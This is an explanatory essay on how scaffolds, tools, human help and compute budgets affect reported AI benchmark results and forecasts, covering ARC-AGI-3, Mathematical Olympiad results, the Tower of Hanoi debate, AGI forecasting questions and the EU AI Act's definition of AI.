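When a coding agent builds a game on Unreal Engine, part of the result comes from software that people wrote beforehand. Developers testing a model have to choose whether to allow such tools, just as teachers choose whether to allow calculators in an exam, depending on what they want to test. A *scaffold*, which some sources call a harness, is the code, prompts, tools and memory that people place around a model to help it do a task. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives the example of a calculator app that a model can use for arithmetic. Other scaffolds control what the model remembers between steps, or check its answers and prompt it to try again.

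### What to score

One view is that evaluators should score the whole system, because that is what people use. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders recommend tests that use the same settings as the company's own products. A test with too little scaffolding can also miss an ability the model has, so the *International AI Safety Report* recommends scaffolding and careful prompting when someone wants to establish that a model *cannot* do something.

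Others want to score the model alone. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI by ten abilities taken from the psychology of human intelligence, and argues that outside aids can hide gaps in a model's abilities. It calls such workarounds "capability contortions". A model that often misremembers facts will give better answers if it can look them up with a search tool, but its memory is still unreliable. Someone who sees only the better answers may misjudge how close general intelligence is. Some forecasting questions have a related rule that one unified system must do every task.

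*From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) takes a middle position. People rely on notebooks and calculators, but they carry the habit from one task to the next, and they can still work, less efficiently, when the calculator breaks. The paper applies the same standard to AI systems. If a search database is noisy or partly switched off, the system should perform somewhat worse but still work.

This is a mild form of removal test, and for some milestones it is too strict. People accept that someone who multiplies two ten-digit numbers in seconds needs a calculator to do it that fast. The model deserves more credit if its scaffold works on hundreds of tasks than if somebody wrote the scaffold after studying the test. It also matters whether the model wrote its own tools. A model that only calls a planner has not done the search, but if it wrote the planner, it has at least specified the search.

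### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs reasoning tests for AI, launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 with a strict rule on scaffolds. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes each game as a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The player has a few keys, an undo button and sometimes a click, and must work out without instructions what the keys do, how the game works and what counts as winning. The foundation kept only games that at least two of ten members of the public could finish on first sight.

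The score depends on how many actions the player needs:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

The human figure comes from a typical person who finished the level on a first attempt. If that person took 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and a cap limits the reward for beating the human figure. Thinking and tool calls inside the model don't count as actions. A total of 25% can therefore mean that an AI finished every game with twice as many actions as a person, or that it finished a few games efficiently and failed the rest.

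At launch, every model on the official leaderboard got the same five-sentence prompt, with no tools and no scaffold beyond the bare interface. The foundation wanted to measure the model's intelligence rather than the scaffold designer's. To show how easily a designer's intelligence can be mistaken for a model's, it released a program that scores 100% on the 25 public games by replaying human moves, though official scores come from private games.

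The foundation also cited a scaffold that Duke University researchers had built while working with three of the public games. The scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, TR87, but on BP35 the model scored 0% with or without it. The foundation concluded that success with specially engineered scaffolds doesn't carry over to unseen games. This example doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because the Duke researchers had no access to either game and their scaffold worked on TR87. By the standard of *From Checklists to Clusters*, the model's success on TR87 was still brittle, because it scored 0% without the scaffold.

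### The same model with and without its memory

The best model at launch, Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, which OpenAI still found strangely low for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI found two causes in the official setup. The setup deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving only its past moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest parts of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters.

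OpenAI switched on two general settings from its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning, and the other summarises old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without any provider's special settings keeps comparisons fair.

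Both sides were partly right, and ARC Prize has since changed its policy. It tested OpenAI's next large model in both setups, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says the leaderboard will now show both results, labeled. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, while the "provider adapter" setup uses the developer's own memory features. The table combines these results with later ones from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) and the July score from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

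| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | not given |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | by December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | not given |

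(Zvi Mowshowitz's review of Fable 5.2 in November gave 79% for the standard setup.)

The scores below 1% show that the models of March 2026 could hardly play under the official rules, but as TR87 makes clear, those scores don't rule out that the models could play under other conditions.

GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% can be compared with those early scores and with Fable 5.2's 81.2%, because all the models had the same minimal help. The best score in that column rose from 0.5% to 81.2% in under nine months, and a better scaffold can't explain the gain. Under the generality reading, this is the strongest evidence in the table, since general models learned unfamiliar games with almost no outside support.

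The 100% score is more relevant to practical use. GPT-6.2 Astra earned it with its developer's memory features on, which are not specific to games. It finished every level and, averaged over each game, needed no more actions than the human baseline. This setup is also arguably closer to the human test in one respect, since human players remember why they made their last move. But the score doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than Fable 5.2, which has no score with comparable features. Fable is ahead on the only setup where both have a score.

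Journalists made this kind of mistake in September. The most widely quoted comparison set GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the adapter beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard setup. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet had printed the comparison too, and gives the fair one as 62.7% against 7.8%. It adds that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% through the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", higher than its score on the standard setup at maximum effort.

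### Scaffolds from other people, and tools from the model

Good scaffolds have brought weaker models to almost the same score. Strands Agents, which makes a general toolkit for building agents, reports 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with its scaffold, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The company has an obvious interest in such a result, but the result fits the pattern. Once the scaffold is good enough, nearly every model scores close to 100%, and the test can no longer separate a strong model from an average one.

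*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these scaffolds. It has the model turn the coloured grid into objects and quantities, write the game's rules as a program, test that program against everything that has happened so far, and then use it to plan. The model writes all the code, but people supplied the method, which would be familiar to a physicist. Using it, Claude models scored about 99% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones.

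GPT-6 Astra did something similar with less guidance. On the standard setup, it invented a compact notation for its notes, in which "extend 8 to 3" meant lengthening the mechanism of colour 8. ARC Prize also tested it in a scaffold called PRO-LONG, where it could run code. In a maze game with guards, the model first wrote a program to find its way around, then wrote others that covered the combat rules, predicted the guards' patrols, and compared its predictions with what it saw. ARC Prize treats the scores from this setup as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because human testers had no code interpreter. That is right for comparing the model with people, but for judging the model itself, it matters more that the model wrote the programs.

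Gary Marcus, who criticized the robot hand, has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he calls the result "extraordinarily" vindicating and says the key question is how robust the ability is outside such tests. Neither he nor ARC Prize regards the score as proof of AGI.

The ARC Prize Foundation had expected ideas to move from scaffolds into models. Step-by-step reasoning did so. It began as a way of prompting older models, and OpenAI later trained o1 to do it. A scaffold that helps one model may therefore be useless to the next, or even make its results worse. ARC Prize (2026) notes that one of three winning entries at the first stage of its 2026 competition had its best run with all the extra machinery turned off.

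### The Mathematical Olympiad in 2024 and 2025

In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that two systems had solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. They earned 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem, and AlphaProof, which combines a language model with the proof assistant Lean, solved the other three.

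The contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each. People translated the problems for the two systems, as they had for the original AlphaGeometry. The systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others. Timothy Gowers, one of the two mathematicians who marked the solutions, said that contestants would undoubtedly have scored higher with that much time.

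A year later OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced 35 points, enough for gold. Their models read the official problems and wrote proofs in ordinary English within the time limit. OpenAI said that its model had used no tools and no internet. The rise from 28 points to 35 represents one more solved problem. The change in conditions was the larger advance, because the 2025 models worked without human translators, a proof assistant or extra days. The 2025 results are much stronger on the generality reading in particular, since the models were general language models and the 2024 systems were specialised provers.

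Google DeepMind still gave its model a collection of good solutions to mathematical problems and some general hints on tackling Olympiad questions. Former medallists marked OpenAI's proofs for the company, while the Olympiad's own coordinators marked Google's.

Terence Tao, a gold medallist himself at 13, posted a warning on Mastodon that July about treating AI ability as a single quantity. He asked readers to imagine a team leader who changes the rules for six human contestants. The leader might:

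- give them several days for each problem
- rewrite the problems in a form that they find easier
- let them use calculators, algebra software, proof assistants or the internet
- have the whole team work together on each problem
- nudge them when they go down the wrong path
- submit only the best of their six solutions
- withdraw quietly if nobody solves enough, so that no failure appears in the record

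The students would still have produced every solution, but a team that might not reach bronze under the normal rules could reach gold under these. Tao concluded that one should be wary of comparing AI models with each other, or with contestants, unless someone other than the competing teams set the conditions. He also imagined the students spending their four and a half hours inside an expensive machine that gives them months of thinking time. A model that runs many lines of reasoning in parallel can do a lot of computation in the same period, so keeping to the time limit doesn't make the contest equal.

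An experiment soon supported his view. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a publicly available model. With the best of 32 separate attempts selected for each problem, the model earned 31.6% of the marks, or about 13 points, short of the 19 needed for bronze. Huang and Yang built a scaffold in which the same model repeatedly criticised and revised its own proofs, and it then solved five of the six problems.

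### Tower of Hanoi by hand and by program

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper by six researchers at Apple, tested reasoning models on four puzzles. The argument afterwards was mostly about Tower of Hanoi, which looks much easier than an Olympiad problem. The player must move a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg as a stopping place. Only one disc may move at a time, and no disc may rest on a smaller one.

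To move *n* discs, one moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disc, and then moves the *n* − 1 back on top of it. A program needs only a few lines to do this:

```
def move(n, start, spare, target):
    if n > 0:
        move(n - 1, start, target, spare)
        print(start, "to", target)
        move(n - 1, spare, start, target)
```

A stack of n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which comes to 127 for 7 discs, 255 for 8 and 32,767 for 15. The Apple researchers did not let the models run code. The models had to write out every move, and a single mistake made the answer wrong. They did well on small stacks, but beyond a certain size their success rate fell to zero. Near that point they also began to reason less, although they had room for more. Giving them the procedure in the prompt made hardly any difference.

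Marcus called the paper a possible knockout blow for language models. He pointed out that Herbert Simon had solved the puzzle with classical AI in 1957.

The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) by Alex Lawsen, who listed the model Claude Opus as a co-author. It made three objections. First, the longest solutions would not fit within the models' output limits, and the models sometimes wrote that they were stopping early for that reason. Second, some versions of another puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution, yet models were marked as failing them. Third, when Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disc puzzle, they wrote one easily. He later said that the paper had begun as a joke and contained mistakes, but the point about River Crossing was correct.

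The output limit explains only part of the result. A model that writes about ten tokens (pieces of words) per move needs around 41,000 tokens for 12 discs and 82,000 for 13, so the 64,000 available are enough for up to 12 discs. The failures began with far fewer. Marcus replied that 8 discs take only 255 moves. By his reading, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved just under 80% of the puzzles with 7 discs and almost none with 8.

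One might also blame the all-or-nothing scoring. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, its chance of a perfect list is

p^(2ⁿ − 1)

With *p* = 0.999, that gives 88% for 7 discs, 36% for 10 and 2% for 12, so a small, constant error rate can look like a collapse. But this doesn't fit Claude's results either. Eight discs take about twice as many moves as seven, so a success rate of 80% should have dropped to about 64%. Something else must have gone wrong on the longer lists, such as the model stopping partway.

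Marcus welcomed the programs as a small victory for systems that combine neural networks with symbols, but he objected that solutions to Tower of Hanoi are all over the web, so producing one doesn't prove understanding. That objection is fair. GPT-6 Astra's solvers for the maze game are better evidence, because ARC Prize designs its games to be unlike existing ones.

Later experiments varied the amount of help:

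- *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) let models solve the puzzle a few moves at a time, which removes the problem of length. They still stumbled at around 8 discs. On versions of River Crossing that have a solution, they coped with more than 100 pairs of travellers.
- *Thinking Isn't an Illusion* (Song, Yue and Zhang, 2025) gave models a Python interpreter and a scratchpad. Reasoning models then did better than ordinary ones at every level of difficulty.
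- *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) solved the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The scaffold asked a small model for one move at a time, told it the rule for choosing that move, and settled each answer by a vote.

In the last of these, a language model chose all million moves, so the system passes a strict method reading that the fifteen-disc programs would fail. But the scaffold did the planning, and the model only had to apply a simple rule reliably. A model that writes the five-line program has arguably shown more understanding of the puzzle, even though it chooses none of the moves itself. The Apple results remain good evidence that the models of early 2025 were poor at carrying out a long procedure unaided. They are weak evidence about whether those models could solve the puzzle, and they don't show what a user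 with a code interpreter would get.

### What a report should state

Most of these arguments were about conditions that a few lines in the announcement could have clarified. The table gives six such details for two of the results.

| Item | Olympiad result, 2024 | GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Lean and a geometry engine | memory features only |
| Author of the scaffold | Google DeepMind | OpenAI supplied the features, ARC Prize ran the test |
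| Task-specific code | yes, especially for geometry | none reported |
| Human help | people translated the problems | none reported |
| Attempts | not stated in the announcement | best of six reasoning settings (range 96.7% to 99.9%) |
| Time or cost | up to three days a problem | $18,817 |

The number of attempts is the easiest item to leave out of a reported result. Zeng and colleagues disclose their rule for repeat attempts, so readers can allow for it. Their scaffold ran every game with one model, then reran any game that scored below 80 with another model or a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score. That is a reasonable way to win games, but it raises the total, just as Tao's team leader does by submitting only the best solution.

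Cost can change the meaning of a score even when nothing else differs. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which scored 88% on the first version of ARC-AGI in December 2024 with a practically unlimited computing budget, while earlier competitors had worked under tight limits. The paper puts the score at 53% after adjusting for budget. More help doesn't always cost more, though. GPT-6 Astra's best run with the adapter was about $7,000 cheaper than its best run on the standard setup, because the model didn't have to work out each game afresh at every move. The adapter run still cost roughly $340 per game across 55 games, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game they tried, plus $5 if they finished it.

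## How should a forecast define "AI"?

Forecasters have to set the conditions of a test years ahead, before they know what kind of program will do the task, whereas a laboratory can describe the conditions after running the test. Forecasters set them in the *resolution criteria*, the written rules for judging whether a forecast came true. If the criteria require only that "AI" do something, the scorer has to choose between the outcome, method, generality and added-value readings, and two scorers may choose differently.

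AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, collected some of the best-known forecasts of this kind by surveying AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), had 2,778 respondents. It asked when each of 39 tasks would become "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. The 2016 survey included 32 of these tasks, some with slightly different wording.

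### Clauses that keep out existing software

The sorting task requires a system to *learn* to sort lists much longer than any it trained on, "without being given the form of the solution". A spreadsheet's sort button fails because it didn't learn to sort. The quoted condition also excludes some neural networks. The survey mentions one type that could sort long lists, but only after training on step-by-step records of a sorting program, which contained much of the method.

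Another task is to write readable Python code for simple algorithms such as quicksort, which splits a list into smaller and larger numbers and then does the same to each part. The system gets only a definition of a sorted list and several examples of quicksort sorting lists. The question's wording requires the system to write code that sorts, "rather than just being able to sort lists", which excludes ordinary sorting programs because they don't write code.

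The Go task is to beat the best players after training on only as many games as they have played. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, but the survey estimates that it had played about a hundred million games against itself, while Lee had played perhaps 50,000 in his life. The limit on training games therefore excludes AlphaGo, which is a hybrid system, but it doesn't exclude classical software. A hand-written program that trained on no games would qualify if anyone could write one that played well enough.

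Other tasks have no such clause. Any type of program would count if it won the World Series of Poker, or if it beat the best human players at new levels of Angry Birds, a game about knocking down towers with a catapult.

The survey's main question also doesn't specify a method. It defines high-level machine intelligence as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Unaided" presumably means without human help. The definition leaves open whether classical programs count as machines and whether one machine has to do everything. Read literally, it would allow a solver to write the timetables and a language model to answer the phone.

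That is a sensible choice for a question about jobs, because employers have no reason to care how the machine works. It also makes little difference to the forecast date, since classical programs are nowhere near doing every task. But the same wording would be useless for forecasting a single task like sorting, which unaided machines have done better than people for decades.

The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. Another question also used the phrase "unaided machines" but asked about every occupation instead of every task, and the corresponding date was 2116. Grace and colleagues can't fully explain the gap of almost seventy years. Defining "machine" carefully therefore doesn't guarantee that respondents will understand the rest of a question in the same way.

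### Who sorted the lists?

In February 2023 a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities scored the 32 forecasts from 2016. He judged that AI had done 10 of the tasks, including sorting. The survey respondents had expected about nine by then.

His evidence was a published algorithm that sorted up to a billion numbers, on average 3.38 times as fast as the standard C++ routine. People designed the algorithm, but it has a learned part that estimates from a sample how the numbers are distributed. The program uses this estimate to put each number close to its final place, and ordinary code corrects the remaining errors. The program therefore learns about the numbers, not how to sort them. Its designers gave it the form of the solution, so by the survey's wording it should probably have failed. The scorer's table lists the task only as "Efficiently sort very large lists", which leaves out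 the learning.

Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts felt strongly that language models should not count for the sorting milestones. According to the blogger Scott Alexander, Stein-Perlman's reason was that the questions required a certain type of neural network to do the task in a certain way. Stein-Perlman added that the scorer's evidence for the list-sorting task was not a language model, and confirmed that he had deferred to the scorer there. This did not settle whether a hand-designed algorithm met the conditions any better than a language model would have.

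They also disagreed, at least at first, about the Python task. Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, had trained on public code that included examples of quicksort, but under the question's wording the system is "given only" a definition and some examples. The scorer took "given" to mean what the system receives when it does the task. He compared this with the StarCraft task, where a system must beat the best players "given a video of the screen" but can surely train on more than that video. His reading is natural, but it would allow a model that has memorised quicksort to pass, and it is hard to see why the survey would have specified the examples so carefully if memorisation was acceptable.

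Alexander was working on his own scoring and planned to count translation and high-school essays as achieved and transcription as not achieved, the opposite of the scorer's rulings. He also persuaded the scorer to change two rulings, on winning at StarCraft and on explaining a computer's moves in a game.

In 2022, survey respondents still thought several tasks were years away, though the scorer considered them already done. Either the respondents had missed recent progress, as both he and Alexander suspected, or they interpreted the tasks more strictly than he did.

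### How much one ruling matters

The scorer summarised the forecasts with a *Brier score*. For each forecast, one takes the probability *p* and subtracts the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is the average of the squared differences:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A forecast of 90% contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the scorer rules that the milestone was met, and 0.9² = 0.81 if not. The final score is the average across milestones, so with 32 milestones this one ruling changes it by 0.80 ÷ 32 = 0.025. The ruling changes the score by the same amount in the opposite direction for a 10% forecast, while a 50% forecast contributes 0.25 either way.

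The published score was 0.21. If the respondents had expected everything to take one and a half times as long, they would have scored 0.26, and if they had expected everything correspondingly sooner, 0.29. The scorer concluded that they had been fairly accurate. But these alternative scores differ from the published one by only two or three times the effect of one ruling.

Readers can use his published table to work out what would have happened if he had ruled the other way on each disputed task. The survey asked about probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, and he gave each forecast the highest of these whose date had passed.

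| Milestone | Probability used | His ruling | Score with the opposite ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort very large lists | 50% | met | 0.21 |
| Write code for quicksort | 10% | met | 0.19 |
| Transcribe speech | 10% | met | 0.19 |
| Translate like a bilingual person | 10% | not met | 0.24 |
| Write a good history essay | 10% | not met | 0.24 |
| Beat the best StarCraft players | 50% | not met | 0.21 |

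The ruling on sorting made no difference to the score, because the forecast was 50%. The rulings on the four 10% forecasts matter much more. The respondents' score would have been 0.16 if all four had favoured them and 0.26 if all four had gone against them. Depending on the rulings, the same forecasts could therefore look clearly better or slightly worse than answering 50% to everything.

The scorer also counted only tasks that someone had publicly done, while the survey asked what a lab *could* do. The respondents gave a 90% chance that Angry Birds would be feasible within six years. It hadn't happened by 2023, mostly, he thought, because no lab had seriously tried. If he was right, the respondents may have lost points for a correct answer.

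### Does a model that calls a chess engine count as one system?

The forecasting site Metaculus has a long-running question that takes the generality reading. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, requires a single "unified" system to pass four tests:

- convince judges that it is human, in a test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots
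- match human scores on Winograd schemas, sentences in which working out what a pronoun refers to takes common sense
- reach the 75th percentile in mathematics on the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play

To count as unified, the system should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question or report its progress during the game. A set of specialised parts joined for the tests doesn't qualify. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) describes the rule as excluding "four different ad hoc AIs cobbled together".

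Suppose one of the tests were chess, and a language model played by sending every position to Stockfish. The model should fail, because Stockfish is specialised for chess, the model would play much worse without it, and the rule against joined parts seems to be aimed at such cases. It should fail even though it would be running the whole performance and could describe the game as it went along, which is roughly what the criteria give as signs of unity. A model that used a general tool, like a Python interpreter, would have a better claim to pass. The criteria don't mention a model that uses the interpreter to write its own chess engine during the test, but it should probably pass, because everything specific to chess would have come from the one system.

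Forecasters have argued more about the opposite problem, a system that is unified but not general. On a discussion forum, one forecaster defended the question, arguing that any single system able to pass four such different tests could do many other things too. A critic answered that a developer could train GPT-5 further on each test. The same network would then handle all four, with no separate parts to find, and might be no better at anything else. The defender accepted this but said that nobody seemed to be doing it. The critic had found a real gap, because "unified" restricts only how a system is built, so a developer can still train it for the specific tests. Adding a fifth test that nobody knew about in advance would have closed the gap.

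Others mainly doubted that anyone would bother to combine language and video games. One forecaster moved the expected date of the milestone from 2034 to 2026 after DeepMind presented Gato in 2022. Gato was a single network that could chat, play Atari games and control a robot arm. A trader on the betting site Manifold bet against the milestone in *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* because of Montezuma's Revenge and the "unified" rule.

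The question was still open in the second half of 2026, when the median forecast on Metaculus was 3 September 2027. That was only six weeks earlier than the forecast made in late October 2025. In about the same period, the forecast for a harder question, about a fully general AI, moved from June 2033 to November 2030. AI improved greatly in those months, so it is odd that the forecast for the easier milestone hardly moved.

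The remaining obstacles probably have little to do with ability. The criteria allow fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, which is hard to guarantee for a model trained on much of the web. Judges in a Turing test can often identify a commercial chatbot by asking for something its developer forbids. The Loebner Prize has been inactive for years, and the site closed its question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) with the result "Ambiguous". Someone also has to run all four tests on the same system, and a lab whose model solves open problems in mathematics may see no reason to run them.

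### Beaten in spirit

Even a forecaster who scores her own predictions can find that she didn't say what she meant. In January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra made ten predictions for the year, giving five easier tasks about an 80% chance and five harder ones about a 20% chance. She scored them in August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026).

One of the harder tasks was to write, "from scratch", a paper that a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science could publish. By August AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, and Cotra thought that this prediction had clearly come true. Several people replied on X that the agents couldn't explain their research well enough to write the paper themselves. Cotra had mostly been thinking about the mathematics when she made the prediction, so she called the result ambiguous but "beaten in spirit". A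 20% forecast has a Brier score of 0.64 if the milestone was met and 0.04 if not, which changes the average over ten predictions by 0.06.

A model wrote the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October. That helps the case for the stricter reading, though someone would still have to judge whether a top journal would accept the writing.

Cotra's predictions about games were easier to score because she had specified the scaffold. An AI had to play Pokémon, or a game of similar difficulty, as well as a typical ten-year-old. It could not be specially trained for the game, and its scaffold could give no more help than the existing Claude Plays Pokémon scaffold. In June, Anthropic's Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, and she counted the prediction as met.

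For the card game Slay the Spire 2, she required the AI to use a generic scaffold and match the win rate of a top player after 50 hours of practice. One project had met neither requirement. Its agents won 6 of 10 games at the lowest difficulty but none of 21 games two levels higher, and they used a scaffold that the project's developers had optimised for the game.

She couldn't decide whether an AI could organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests. Every component seemed to exist, but she had not seen an agent do the whole job. She suggested that agents might manage it only with more setup and expense than anyone would want for a party, and the prediction, which included a party budget, didn't limit spending on the AI.

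### What to write down in advance

These cases suggest what a question about a capability milestone should contain:

1. The reading. If any machine counts, the question should say so. If only a learned model counts, it should say whether hybrids do, and whether the model may write a classical program that then does the task.
2. The best classical result at the time of writing, with the name of the program and the conditions of the test. Those conditions matter, since Wu's method solved 10 geometry problems for one team and 15 for another.
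3. The permitted tools and human help. In September 2026, a question about whether AI would score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 would have had two answers, because GPT-6 Astra passed that mark with its developer's memory features but not on the standard setup.
4. The budget, in time, money and number of attempts.
5. What happens if a classical program gets there first. Suppose someone had asked in May 2025 when AI would improve on AlphaEvolve's packing of 26 circles. FICO's solver did so a month later. The question could count that result, ignore it and wait for a learned model, or make the solver's figure the new one to beat.

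The rule on human help matters most for the largest achievements. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance that within 27 years AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, "without more input from humans". The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, doesn't qualify because Levent Alpöge guided Claude for months. OpenAI's results from single prompts are more likely to qualify, depending on which of the problems count as long-standing.

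Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. Judged by the Riemann proof alone, this forecast has a Brier score of 0.9025 if the question allows human guidance and 0.0025 if it requires the AI to work alone.

To see the rules at work, take a vague question: "Will AI be better at planning than ordinary software by the end of 2028?" A more precise version might read:

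> Before 1 January 2029, will a language model sold for general use solve more planning tasks than the planners LAMA, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu combined? The test must have 360 new tasks of similar difficulty from the eight domains that Corrêa and colleagues used. A task counts for the planners if any of the three solves it. In the 2026 comparison, the planners solved at least 253 tasks between them, and the best model solved 245. The model gets each task in PDDL and must write the plan itself, without running code or calling other programs. It has one attempt, 30 minutes and $10 per task, with no human help. Each planner has 30 minutes, one processor core and 8 GiB of memory per task. Any working plan counts, whatever its length. Planners released later do not count. If nobody publishes such a test in time, the question is void.

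This version combines the method and generality readings. The outcome reading would leave nothing to forecast, because planners have solved tasks like these for years. The ban on running code matters a lot because a short program can solve every Blocksworld and Spanner task. Someone interested in added value should lift the ban and compare the model with the best planner available on the closing date.

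### When precise criteria miss the point

The longer question may differ from the one the forecaster originally cared about. Perhaps they wanted to know whether a company could soon let a language model plan its deliveries. But the test accepts roundabout routes and doesn't check whether the model can read an ordinary request. A model could therefore pass and be of little use to the company, or fail and still be very useful.

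Much of the argument over the "weakly general" question is about the gap between its title and its resolution criteria. People quote its median as the date when weak AGI will arrive, and critics reply that it forecasts when a system will meet four specific criteria. Some forecasters may also be answering the title more than the criteria, and if others are answering the criteria, the median is hard to interpret.

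Precise criteria also bias the choice of tasks. Cotra notes that she chose her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are disproportionately easy for AI. Checking whether an AI had a perfect score at the Mathematical Olympiad was simple, and several got one in July 2026. By her account, AI was still far from being able to organise a wedding, which involves months of small judgements that nobody could list in advance. A forecaster who asks only about easily specified tasks will therefore tend to overestimate how fast AI is improving at other tasks.

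Long criteria can also cause problems. Alexander complains that prediction markets constantly exploit the wording of their resolution criteria. Each extra clause can also fail, as the one about the Loebner Prize did.

One remedy is to state the question's purpose at the start and name someone to judge by that purpose if the criteria fail. The question about fully general AI partly does this, since a committee can settle it by majority vote if there is no demonstration or credible statement from a developer. Committee members may still disagree, as Stein-Perlman and the scorer did about quicksort, but with a stated purpose, they would at least know whether the question was about learning to sort or about getting the list sorted.

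Cotra's approach is probably good enough for a private forecast. She wrote a sentence or two for each prediction, and when one turned out to be ambiguous, she explained what she had meant and how she ruled. That works because nobody loses anything if readers disagree with her ruling. Strangers betting money on the answer need a longer definition.

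## Do laws on AI cover solvers and hand-written rules?

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers some programs that learn nothing from data but excludes most hand-written rules. Companies need to know in advance whether the law applies to their software, but the boundary is hard to find even with the official guidelines. The EU and California also have separate rules for the most powerful models. These depend on how much computation went into training, so they never apply to a solver.

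### The weight on "infers"

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the Act's definition into seven parts:

1. The system runs on a machine.
2. It has some autonomy, so it can produce an output without a person controlling each step.
3. It may adapt after deployment, but doesn't have to.
4. It has objectives, which may be explicit or implicit.
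5. It infers from its input how to generate outputs.
6. Those outputs are things like predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.
7. They can influence a physical or virtual environment.

Almost any useful program meets every condition except inference. A payroll program, for example, calculates people's pay by itself and changes what arrives in their bank accounts. The European Commission therefore treats inference as the condition that separates AI from other software.

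To decide whether a system infers, the Commission looks mainly at how people built it and asks whether they used an "AI technique". Producing an output from an input isn't enough, because a pocket calculator does that too. The techniques are machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. The latter draw conclusions from facts and rules that experts have encoded.

Both come from Recital 12, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble. The same recital excludes systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025) points out that recitals guide interpretation but are not binding. This exclusion is awkward to interpret because people also write the rules of an expert system, so readers must work out how a program that reasons with human rules differs from one that just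 executes them.

### How search and optimisation left the law and came back

In its 2021 proposal, the Commission defined AI by a list of techniques that included machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, statistical approaches, and search and optimisation methods. Under that definition, solvers, Deep Blue and car navigation systems were all built with AI techniques.

That October, Ireland warned in *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021) that the definition could capture "ordinary automated processes", burden companies disproportionately and hamper innovation. It wanted trained models and task-oriented knowledge to be fundamental to the definition.

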